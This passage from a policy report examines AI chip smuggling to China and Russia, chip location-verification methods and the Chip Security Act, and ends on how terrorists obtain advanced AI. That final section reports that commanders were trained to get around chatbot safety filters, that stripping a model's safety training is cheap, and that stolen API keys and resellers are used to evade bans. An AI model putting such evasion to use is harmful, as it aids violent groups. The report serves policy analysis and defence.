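- at 25% detection: 150,000 ÷ 0.25 = 600,000
- at 80% detection: 150,000 ÷ 0.80 ≈ 190,000

Proven deliveries can set only a minimum for the amount of smuggling, because undetected smuggling leads to no indictment and prosecutors may keep a case sealed for months after they discover it. Alleged cases do not set even a minimum, since courts have not tested most of the allegations. For this reason, Epoch AI calls its tally of alleged cases, which comes to almost 300,000 H100 equivalents, "neither a ceiling nor a floor".

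Trade records offer a partial check on smuggling estimates. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the price per unit of computing power in the largest American smuggling prosecution, the missing $3.2 billion would buy about 180,000 H100 equivalents, more than a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate. Smuggling may not explain the whole gap, because China records imports by the country that made them. A server built in Malaysia and sold through a third country can therefore appear in China's statistics as an import from Malaysia without appearing in Malaysia's as an export to China.

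Individual shipments are much harder to find. *Covert Compute* (2026), by C4ADS, a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, traced 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips to China and Hong Kong through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth about $13.4 million. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought 56 restricted chips as part of larger contracts. C4ADS considers its totals far too low, and comparison with the criminal cases supports this.

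None of these estimates includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. In *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026), Erich Grunewald, who also co-wrote the CNAS estimate, puts smuggled and remotely used chips together at almost half of China's AI compute. His example is Megaspeed, the Singaporean company under American investigation, which rented Nvidia chips in South-East Asia to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Such rentals were generally legal until the rule of November 2026.

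Prices suggest that the rules do bind China, despite so much leakage. One smuggler in Epoch AI's list sold about $180 million worth of chips for $230 million, a 28% premium, and another sold about $50 million worth for $103 million, a 106% premium. Buyers would not pay these premiums if they could order from Nvidia. Smuggling at Epoch AI's median estimate would have raised China's compute by about 55% over what it could get legally. Because capability grows with the logarithm of compute, that increase gives about a fifth of the capability gain from a tenfold increase (log₁₀ 1.55 ≈ 0.19).

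For some chips, Beijing now restricts imports more tightly than Washington restricts exports. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because the Chinese government had not approved large-scale imports to the mainland. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 have entered the mainland since Washington agreed in December 2025 to allow the sales.

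### From the seller to the final user

In the largest prosecution, chips allegedly passed through several apparently respectable companies before reaching China. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the Californian server maker Super Micro, along with a manager in its Taiwan office and an outside broker. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* sets out the alleged route. A company in South-East Asia ordered servers in its own name. Many of them were assembled in the United States and shipped through Taiwan to the buyer. A logistics firm then repacked the servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

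The company, identified as the Bangkok firm OBON in press reports that Grunewald cites, bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. At least $510 million worth allegedly went to China in a few weeks of spring 2025, nearly 40 times the value of everything C4ADS traced in three years. The conspirators allegedly filled a warehouse with thousands of non-working replicas to satisfy auditors, and a surveillance camera recorded two men using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto them. Grunewald points out that servers worth $2.5 billion would need over 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, while all of Thailand has only a few hundred. Comparing those figures could have led someone to question where OBON planned to run the servers.

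The March charges were vague about who the final users were. On 8 December 2026 prosecutors added a Chinese executive, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, to the case and alleged that the defendants had diverted servers on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports that some of those customers had ties to the Chinese military, and that one of Shao's companies develops parts for Chinese missile and radar systems. After Super Micro put a compliance hold on Megaspeed, Liaw allegedly responded by asking the broker to order more than 1,000 servers through a Japanese company instead, according to Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers*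 (2026). The broker pleaded guilty in October. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and the other two men are fugitives.

Megaspeed denies smuggling, and the number of its chips that are missing is disputed. It imported at least 136,000 chips between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia's auditors at first found only about 86,000, though Nvidia later said it had located substantially all of them. Because of this uncertainty, Epoch AI assumed that between zero and 50,000 had reached China.

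In a similar but much smaller case in Florida, prosecutors charged four people in November 2025 over a Tampa company called Janford Realtor, which, despite its name, sold no property. The company allegedly bought Nvidia chips through an Alabama dealer and used false customs papers to send 400 A100s to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Agents stopped two more shipments. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* describes another case, in which three defendants allegedly tried to get millions of dollars' worth of chips from a California hardware company and send them to China through Thailand.

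Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a Senate committee in December that diversion probably came from the "customer's customer's customer". Oreskovic (2026), in *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*, quotes the remark to explain why Nvidia finds diversion hard to control. The remark also fits the Florida route, but prosecutors say the biggest scheme ran through a senior executive of one of Nvidia's direct customers.

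### Cases involving Russia, Iran and North Korea

Public evidence about the smaller targets is thin, and most of it concerns Russia. In October 2024 Bloomberg reported, from trade records, that an Indian drug company had exported 1,111 of Dell's most advanced servers to Russia in five months, for about $300 million. India has not joined the sanctions on Russia. Each server of that model holds eight AI chips, and the price of about $270,000 apiece fits a server full of H100s. If that is what they contained, Russia received:

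1,111 × 8 ≈ 8,900 chips

These chips amount to less than 2% of Epoch AI's estimate for China, but they have nearly 18 times the capacity of Yandex's biggest machine in 2021. In a single cluster, they could have trained Llama 3.1 in about four months.

More recent evidence consists mainly of advertisements. *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline*, published by WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese businesses, identifies several Chinese resellers offering restricted Nvidia chips to Russian customers. One of them, Runli Tech, announced in October 2026 that it had 80 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips in Malaysia and could send them through Hong Kong to Russia. Trade data show that the firm has shipped semiconductors and servers to Russian companies, but not that it delivered the B300 servers. WireScreen's analyst, Bethany Allen, judges that Russia is not developing frontier models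 and uses advanced chips mainly to support its defence industry.

Iran and North Korea hardly appear in public accounts of AI chip smuggling. Prosecutors have charged many people with sending electronics to Iran for drones and missiles, but the prominent cases about data-centre chips concern China. This is weak evidence that no AI chips are smuggled to Iran or North Korea, because Epoch AI, CNAS and ChinaTalk all set out to measure flows to China. A shipment of ten servers would also be far easier to miss than a shipment of ten thousand.

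### What the countries in between have paid

American officials have asked other governments to police a trade that is mostly legal where it takes place. In March 2025 Malaysia's trade minister said Washington wanted his country to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, according to Fortune (2025). He and the digital minister set up a task force, and Malaysia introduced export permits that summer.

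Customs officers have since intercepted some shipments. In June 2026 they stopped 72 servers worth $13 million at Kuala Lumpur's airport, according to OECD's *Malaysia Seizes $13M in Smuggled AI Chips at Kuala Lumpur Airport* (2026). Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes a similar seizure reported in October. In both accounts, the servers were declared as ordinary components and bound for another Asian country. Seizures of this size are tiny compared with a possible $3.2 billion of unrecorded trade.

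Malaysia has also come under suspicion. TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) reports that the country imported $6.45 billion of graphics processors in the first four months of 2025, a surge that prompted talk of smuggling. But Malaysia was building data centres quickly and would have imported many chips anyway. A few weeks later, its government was checking a report, relayed by Fortune (2025), that Chinese engineers had flown in with hard drives full of data to train models on rented chips. That did not require any chips to leave Malaysia, and American law did not yet generally forbid it.

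Singapore has relied on its own fraud law, which allowed it to act without enforcing another country's export controls. In early 2025 its prosecutors charged three men with fraud over $390 million of server sales, alleging in effect that they had lied to suppliers about who would use the machines. One of the men runs Aperia, one of Nvidia's first official cloud partners in the region, and has pleaded not guilty. Taiwan has also acted against its own residents. Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026) reports that prosecutors there indicted nine people in August, accusing them of helping to forge documents for illegal exports.

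The chip rules have delayed the United Arab Emirates' purchases and narrowed its choice of partners. G42 had to cut its Chinese ties to get advanced chips, and even after the campus announcement it waited six months for permission to buy at scale. Microsoft received new licences for its own Emirati data centres in September. The Emirates could bear these terms because it had money and good relations with Washington. Most of the other countries that now need licences, such as Indonesia and Thailand, have less to offer in return.

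American enforcement has few resources for the job. CNAS calculated that smugglers probably made $140 million in profit from just three reported deals, while BIS's annual budget for enforcing all export controls was about $55 million.

### Does a rule that binds China also keep chips from smaller states?

Export controls may be why demand for chips looks low in Iran and Russia, so low demand doesn't prove that the controls are pointless. This is clearest in Russia, where Yandex bought thousands of advanced chips while it could, and the Dell servers suggest that buyers still wanted them in 2024. Iran has cheap natural gas and many engineers. Without sanctions and power shortages, it might well have ordered chips as Saudi Arabia and the Emirates have, though on a smaller scale than their orders of hundreds of thousands.

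That argument does not apply to every country in D:5. The Central African Republic, which is in the group, would probably buy almost no AI chips under any rule. Malawi and Burundi are outside the group, and they have hardly any AI data centres either.

If BIS repealed only its chip rules, sanctions would still forbid nearly all direct sales to Iran, North Korea and Russia. But Chinese companies could then order as many chips as they liked, and resellers in Shenzhen and Hong Kong would have large legal stocks near North Korea. WireScreen cites an estimate that China supplies 88% of Russia's advanced chips by value. Controls on China therefore give some protection against its neighbours and trading partners, even if BIS wrote them with Chinese developers in mind.

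Runli Tech's advertisements are a small piece of direct evidence. On 19 November 2026, the day the new licensing requirements took effect, the firm warned its Russian customers that having chips in Malaysia or Hong Kong "no longer guarantees the possibility of legal re-export". BIS had justified the requirements by citing the risk of diversion to China, but they also threatened a route to Russia.

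The same connection works in the other direction when controls on China leak or Washington relaxes them. If 1% of the 466,000 chips in Epoch AI's estimate had moved on to other embargoed states, they would fill more than 580 eight-chip servers, far more than are needed to run a frontier model. The H200s waiting in Hong Kong are a larger stock and a legal one, and Russia already gets many of its chips through the city. Keeping those chips from Russia or Iran depends partly on how carefully Chinese buyers screen their customers.

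## Can exported chips be tracked?

In the Super Micro case, auditors allegedly inspected a warehouse full of replicas while the real servers were on their way to China. A test that only a working chip could pass would have been harder to fool. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, says in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that BIS has no reliable way to know where chips end up after the initial export.

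Location verification means any method of confirming where an exported chip is. American agents have secretly put tracking devices in some shipments they considered suspicious, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). Hidden trackers can expose a particular smuggler, but nobody can hide one in every shipment. Hendrycks and colleagues want chips to report their own locations, and the leading method relies on timing how long a message takes to travel.

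### Timing a reply

The method is called ping-based, or delay-based, location verification. A trusted server, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in it and returns the result. The landmark checks the signature and measures how long the exchange took. Since the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the answer in advance, and a replica can't sign it without the key. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that the method's security depends on the fact that no signal can travel faster than light.

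Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond. The message has to go there and back, so the time gives a maximum distance in kilometres:

maximum distance = round-trip time in milliseconds × 200 ÷ 2

Suppose that a company says its chips are in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km from Singapore, and one of them answers a landmark in Singapore in 8 milliseconds. The chip can be at most 800 km away. It cannot be in Shenzhen, which is some 2,600 km from Singapore, because a reply from there would take at least:

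2 × 2,600 ÷ 200 = 26 milliseconds

A cautious verifier might use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond. The minimum reply time from Shenzhen would then be about 17 milliseconds, and the reply from Kuala Lumpur would still pass.

A slow reply proves very little about where a chip is. A chip that takes 40 milliseconds to answer could be up to 4,000 km away, so it could be in Shenzhen or in Kuala Lumpur on a congested network. Each millisecond the chip spends computing its signature also adds 100 km to the maximum possible distance. *AI Compute Governance*, a tutorial on the method, reports that Amazon's cloud servers answered a user in British Columbia several times faster than Microsoft's did. A verifier therefore needs landmarks that are close to where the chips are supposed to be and have good connections to those places.

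The method is therefore better at clearing honest owners than at proving guilt. CNAS (2025) recommended it for roughly that purpose, as software that would let an owner prove a chip was not in China. If an owner repeatedly fails to prove this, investigators have a reason to visit.

According to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, the method is less precise than GPS but precise enough for export controls, which usually apply by country. With enough landmarks, the median error can be under 100 km, which is easily small enough to tell a chip in Malaysia from one in China. Hanoi is harder because it is less than 150 km from the Chinese border, so a verifier would probably want a landmark in the city and a reply within about a millisecond.

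### Pings or inspectors?

In *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compared five classes of tracking method: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and electronic geolocation. The last class includes GPS, pings and "topology-based" methods, which estimate a chip's position from the networks it connects to.

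To meet the study's criteria, a tracking method must be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Feldgoise told Tavenner that only physical inspections and pings currently meet all four. All the others, including GPS, fall short on security, and some also fall short on accuracy or verifiability.

The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, estimating what the two remaining methods would cost and how many diverted chips they would detect. Inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. This is probably because inspectors have to travel to every site repeatedly, whereas a landmark can query another thousand chips at almost no extra cost.

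The IAPS paper estimated in 2024 that a ping system could cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. That would buy 40 H100s at the price Harithas assumes, about $25,000 each. The estimate could easily be too low, but even a cost a hundred times higher would be only about a fifth of the value of the servers that the Super Micro defendants allegedly sent to China in a few weeks. Following up on the alerts may cost more than sending the pings, and BIS has little money for enforcement.

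Ten million simulations can show that a result holds under many different assumptions about prices and smuggling rates, but not how well pings would work across a million real chips, which nobody has tried. The finding is also only a comparison, so pings could be more cost-effective than the alternative and still miss most smuggling. Feldgoise says that pings have "serious limitations", that the amount of smuggling they would deter is "unknowable", and that BIS should aim to detect and disrupt large smuggling rings rather than expect to prevent smuggling completely.

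CSET recommends combining pings with a small number of physical inspections. If 5,000 chips in Johor stop responding, somebody has to visit to find out whether they have left the country or the building has lost its connection. Inspectors are also the obvious choice for data centres that owners keep offline for security reasons. But they cannot easily monitor chips in transit, and IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* finds little visibility while chips are being shipped or stored. A chip in a crate has no power, so it cannot respond to pings either. The best available signal may be that a chip has not checked in from its destination by the expected date.

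### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga, both Republicans, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. The original bill would have given exporters 180 days after enactment to equip advanced chips with location verification. Within two months of the bill's introduction, lawmakers had changed this to a year, according to the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025). They also changed chips "outfitted with" security mechanisms to chips "secured by" them, which leaves more room for measures outside the chip.

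The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed its version in March 2026. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the main provisions:

- **Basic mechanism, within one year.** The Commerce Secretary must require a mechanism that allows "reliable verification" of whether a chip has been illegally diverted. It applies to covered chips exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country.
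- **Reporting rule, within one year.** Companies must tell BIS when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, or when there is evidence of tampering. They get a reasonable time to check and repair it first.
- **Stronger mechanisms, later.** The Secretary has two years to assess them and may then take up to two more years to require them.

If the bill became law in December 2026, the basic mechanism would be due by December 2027, and the stronger ones might not arrive until December 2030. By then Nvidia will probably have replaced its current chips several times.

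The bill does not require pings, since on-site audits would also satisfy it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that company attestations might too. The Commerce Department would decide. An attestation is only a company's word, so accepting one would give the department little more than the buyers' certificates that smugglers already sign. Rehman, a blogger with no legal background, rightly notes that the bill calls the audits "periodic", which does not mean unannounced, and an owner who knows the date can prepare. IAEA inspectors make some of their visits at short notice for that reason. Rehman also objects that the bill allows but does not require the Commerce Department to keep a record of each exported chip's location and user.

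The bill's sponsors have tried for most of 2026 to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. Huizenga's amendment to the House version, filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) in June, kept the one-year deadline. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026) reported that the Senate version would include the chip-tracking bill and two others. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, such as the B200, to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. The MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment.

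Tim Scott, who heads the Senate Banking Committee and was the last obstacle among the committee chairmen, endorsed the measures on 3 December, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). On the same day, Jensen Huang told Scott's committee that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026). Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reports that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include all three bills and expected to release the final text within days. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Chip Security Act will probably become law. But a late change is possible, since Nvidia successfully lobbied in 2025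 to remove another chip measure, the GAIN AI Act, from that year's defence bill.

### Is it feasible, and is it safe?

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when asked to confirm this, according to Newsroom America. Other evidence supports Foster. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey 2026) notes that developers have demonstrated delay-based verification on H100s, and AI Frontiers reports that a firmware update could add it to existing chips.

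Nvidia later went further, announcing three days before Huang's Senate testimony that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software verifies the identity and location of Nvidia products for BIS audits, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). The requirement weakens the argument that location checks are infeasible, though it covers only some buyers and Nvidia runs the system itself.

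The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues in *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* that the tracking feature could compromise the systems that chips power, including those of American allies. The Center for AI Safety, which supports the bill, replies that the software would reveal only a chip's approximate region, not the model it was training or the data it was processing. On privacy, supporters add that chip operators already collect more sensitive information, such as each chip's power consumption and temperature.

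These replies mostly address the charge of spying and do not rule out bugs. Attackers can probe any software that answers outside messages, and a flaw could affect many chips at once. Keeping the code very small and having it independently tested would reduce the risk.

Foreign buyers may worry more about future controls. The bill does not order a kill switch, as its supporters point out. But the IAPS paper suggests that regulators could later lock or slow down chips in restricted places, and Hendrycks and colleagues proposed chips that stop working without renewed permission. The bill also requires the Commerce Department to study stronger mechanisms. A government that bought 50,000 chips for its hospitals and tax offices could reasonably ask whether an update might let Washington turn them off.

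### Would buyers go elsewhere?

*Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* quotes the Semiconductor Industry Association's warning that "complex, costly, and unproven security features" could undermine global trust in American chips. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* raises a similar concern about buyers turning to chipmakers outside the United States. In Marketplace's *Why would the US location track AI chips* (2025), John Villasenor, a professor of engineering and law, said that tracking could backfire if the goal is to preserve American supremacy in AI.

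Supporters think tracking would increase chip sales. Without it, according to the Center for AI Safety, BIS must either restrict exports broadly or approve them and accept that many chips will be diverted. If officials could confirm that chips stayed in Malaysia, they could approve more sales there. Some companies signed a letter in June backing the bill, although one of them, GeoComply, sells location verification.

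That argument is fairly convincing for countries whose buyers now need a licence. A Malaysian data centre might accept a few pings a day in return for a faster licensing decision. The argument is weaker for Germany or Poland, where most buyers need no licence and would get nothing in exchange. The committee's text covers exports to any foreign country, so German and Polish buyers would face the same requirement.

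China objected to chip tracking before the feature existed. In July 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20 chip, citing American lawmakers' calls for tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. A year later, after the Senate plan emerged, Beijing denounced the three chip bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

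Chinese officials have an understandable reason to distrust a chip that communicates with American servers. But they also want Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, so it is hard to tell how much the tracking itself matters. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) finds that Washington's decision to allow H200 sales does not appear to have altered China's push for self-sufficiency. If so, dropping the tracking requirement would probably not win back many Chinese customers. Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China, though Faisal reports that it sold $2.4 billion of less advanced chips there last quarter.

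### What tracking can detect

Tracking works best against large diversions. Suppose OBON, the Bangkok company in the Super Micro case, had been required to have its servers check in from Thailand every week. When thousands failed to do so, BIS could have started asking questions within weeks, about as quickly as the IAEA aims to detect missing bomb material.

Small losses are much harder to see because chips often go silent for innocent reasons. While training Llama 3.1, Meta logged more than 100 interruptions from faulty chips in 54 days. Suppose that BIS monitors a million chips and that 1% of them are broken, unplugged or offline on any given day:

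1,000,000 × 0.01 = 10,000 silent chips

A data centre that loses contact with 5,000 chips at once is easy to notice, but the theft of one eight-chip server is much harder to spot. Occasional inspections are also likely to miss small thefts. If a tenth of a data centre's chips are missing, an inspector who checks 30 at random has about a 96% chance of finding at least one missing (1 − 0.9³⁰). If eight out of 10,000 are missing, the chance is about 2%.

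Even a state can benefit from a small number of chips. CNAS (2024) observed that training specialised models, such as those that predict protein sequences or generate code, took only tens to hundreds of controlled chips. It said that enforcement agencies would find it highly difficult to keep such small quantities from Chinese buyers.

A more basic problem than the number of chips is that a terrorist group's front company could buy a server in Germany and keep it there, where it would pass every location check. The IAPS report on near-term methods distinguishes between verifying where chips are, who has them and what they are doing. Pings verify only location. A licensed H200 in Shenzhen, China, would also pass, whether a shopping site or a weapons laboratory was using it.

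Renting causes the same difficulty on a larger scale. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that a chip in Singapore could be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. Tang and Tran regard remote access as the easiest route for Chinese developers. Scott raised it in his opening statement (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*), but the Chip Security Act's location checks would not detect it. Detecting it depends on data centres knowing their customers, which is the approach of the November rule.

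The bill would not cover most older chips, because its main requirement would apply only to exports and transfers after the rule took effect. Nvidia could offer an update that adds the feature to older chips, but smugglers would have no reason to install it, and the smuggled chips in Epoch AI's estimate are already in China.

The bill also does not cover most consumer hardware, because ordinary gaming cards and desktop computers fall below the export thresholds. Regulators have good reason not to track hundreds of millions of home computers. A gaming card with 24 gigabytes of memory cannot hold the largest version of Llama 3.1, but it can run an open-weight model with about 20 billion weights, compressed to one byte each, and landmarks would not ping the card to check its location.

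## How could terrorists and other non-state actors obtain advanced AI?

Terrorist groups can skip the most expensive step in obtaining advanced AI, training a model, because others have already done it. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that such groups will rely overwhelmingly on commercial models and open-source tools instead of building frontier systems. They could also try to copy or steal a model that its developer keeps closed, or get one from an insider or a friendly government. Considerable public evidence shows that terrorists and criminals use commercial AI services, but there is very little evidence that they have tried anything harder.

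### Downloading an open-weight model

The largest open-weight models no longer fit on a gaming card, or even on one ordinary server. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026, according to *Guardrails Under Test*, an article in the counterterrorism journal *CTC Sentinel*. It has 2.8 trillion weights, about seven times as many as the largest version of Llama 3.1. Moonshot has since released Kimi K3.1 Pro. The French company Mistral released the weights of Large 4, a trillion-weight model, in late October, according to The Next Web. Amazon released Ergo on 1 December as an American alternative to Chinese models, though The Rundown AI reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro beat it on two coding tests.

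The files are free, but running the biggest ones takes expensive hardware. At one byte per weight, Kimi K3 needs 2,800 gigabytes of memory, and a server with eight H100s has 640:

2,800 ÷ 640 ≈ 4.4, so five servers

Compressing the weights to half a byte each reduces this to three servers, with some loss of quality. A trillion-weight model such as Large 4 needs two, or one if compressed the same way. The chips for Kimi K3 would cost between $600,000 and $1 million at about $25,000 per H100, the price Harithas assumes. Few individuals could pay that, but a large criminal gang or a terrorist organisation that collects taxes could. Either group would also need an engineer who can run one model across several machines. Smaller models take little skill to run and need only a good desktop computer.

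Safeguards offer limited protection. *Guardrails Under Test* reports a pilot study by Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works with technology companies against terrorist use of the internet. The study graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, to requests for help with terrorism. About a third of the responses gave assistance beyond what a web search would return. Open models with their safeguards intact were not always less safe than closed ones, and Falcon3, an open model from Abu Dhabi, ranked among the safest. But two models in the sample whose safety training had been deliberately removed complied with 89% and 100% of the requests.

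Removing a model's safeguards can be cheap. The article cites a case in which it cost less than $200 for a model with 70 billion weights, and another in which it worked on Kimi K2, the predecessor of K3. Models sometimes perform worse afterward, and it is not publicly known whether K3's safeguards can be removed in the same way.

There is little public evidence that terrorists run open-weight models on their own hardware, but this is only weak evidence that they don't, since no company sees the requests. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a related case, in which a consultant used Claude to build a phone-surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. Anthropic banned the account, but the finished platform ran on local models, so the ban did not affect it.

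Pan and Cheng (2025), in *Unleashing AI for Peace*, conclude that safeguards modelled on nuclear inspection are no longer enough. They propose taxing AI models according to how much they could contribute to weapons of mass destruction, to encourage developers to build in protections or restrict access. Many of the leading open models are Chinese, so such a tax would depend heavily on Beijing. *Guardrails Under Test* does not favour banning open models either. It calls for pre-release tests of how easily a model's safeguards can be removed, and for obligations on companies that host open models for others. Hendrycks and colleagues would go further and keep the most dangerous weights unpublished. All these measures have to take effect either before the weights are released or at a company that hosts them.

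### Using a commercial service

Opening an account with a commercial service takes less money and skill than any other route, and requires only a phone or laptop. Chan's *AI risks from non-state actors* puts the cost of using frontier models at several hundred dollars, and many services have free versions.

The most detailed evidence about a terrorist organisation comes from Antonia Juelich, a Cambridge researcher who interviewed 27 former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist movement. According to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*, both of the movement's factions set up AI units and used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. Islamic State had reportedly trained some of the factions' commanders to get around safety filters. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?*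 (2026) adds that leaders allowed only trusted, trained operators to use the tools, and that these operators kept multiple accounts. The operators asked for help with planning attacks, designing explosive devices and fixing weapons. ADF Magazine reports that when trenches around military bases held up their attacks, commanders asked AI how to cross them.

Accounts of the study give different dates for it. Small Wars Journal says most of the interviews took place in 2023 and 2024, while the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) gives 2025 and 2026. ADF Magazine says the interviewees were last involved with the groups in 2024. If so, they were describing models much weaker than today's. Their recollections are also better evidence that the group used chatbots than of how much the chatbots helped. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools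 to Plan Attacks* reports that the group's use of AI remained conventional, though some former members were open to mass-casualty weapons.

Boko Haram may be unusual. *Mapping Terrorist AI Use* (Wells, 2025) describes terrorists' adoption of generative AI as relatively slow. Since then, Tech Against Terrorism (2026) has counted more than 30 public cases in which AI served as an operational assistant in a plot or attack. *Guardrails Under Test* links more than 70 deaths to those cases, though many of the attacks might have happened without AI.

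Developers can sometimes see misuse directly. Anthropic found a group in northern Yemen using Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The group ran several copies of Claude at once, including one to write code, one to do research and one to review the code. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of the requests. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude why it had failed. Anthropic does not name the group. The Houthi movement, which the United States lists as a terrorist organisation, controls most of northern Yemen, but that does not establish who the engineers worked for.

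Criminals often use other people's accounts, and many steal API keys, the codes that let a company's software use a paid AI service. In the spring of 2026 a French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political parties, media and think tanks for a month using only stolen keys. Affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for data theft and extortion, used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A stolen key gives the thief free computing power and makes the thief's activity look like that of the key's owner. Anthropic says the keys came from its customers' systems, not its own.

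Other people buy access from unauthorised resellers. One reseller that Anthropic investigated served more than a dozen unrelated customers through a single account. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking gang offered cheap access to Claude, but secretly gave its customers a different model and stole their login details.

Developers can defend against all this by checking who their customers are, watching for dangerous requests and closing accounts. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026, including only those it knew enough about to study. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, including Russian-speaking criminals who used several ChatGPT accounts to develop malware.

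Determined users soon get around bans. Anthropic shut out a platform that was giving virologists unauthorised access to Claude, but the platform's operator was back within days. Users can also switch developers, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that some already use different models for different parts of an operation. Better safeguards on the strongest models may still help. Only one of the misuse cases Anthropic reported, a case of distillation, involved its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, though Anthropic can report only the misuse it detects.

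### Renting computers

A group that has downloaded a model too big for its own machines can rent larger ones. If an H100 costs $3 an hour, three servers for the compressed version of Kimi K3 would cost:

24 × $3 = $72 an hour

Renting the chips for a week of continuous use costs about $12,000, compared with $600,000 to buy them. A group still needs someone who can set up the model.

Anthropic describes a small team of Russians, apparently freelancers, who rented a machine and trained an image-recognition model on footage of the war in Ukraine. The model was meant to help attack drones tell "enemy" from "friendly" targets. The team claimed to have Russian government funding, which Anthropic could not verify. Such a model needs only a tiny fraction of the compute that a frontier model does.

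A company that rents out computing power can check a customer's identity and cut off the service, though it often cannot see what the customer is running. NTIA, a US telecommunications agency, observed that people are more likely to run large or heavily used models in commercial data centres. A company that hosts an open-weight model and sells access to it can also filter requests, much as developers of closed models do.

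Apart from sanctions on designated terrorists, American rules currently require little of this for small customers. The November 2026 rule on remote access applies only to customers based in Macau or an arms-embargoed state, and only above the equivalent of about 758 H100s. The 24 chips in this example are about 3% of that.

### Copying a model by distillation

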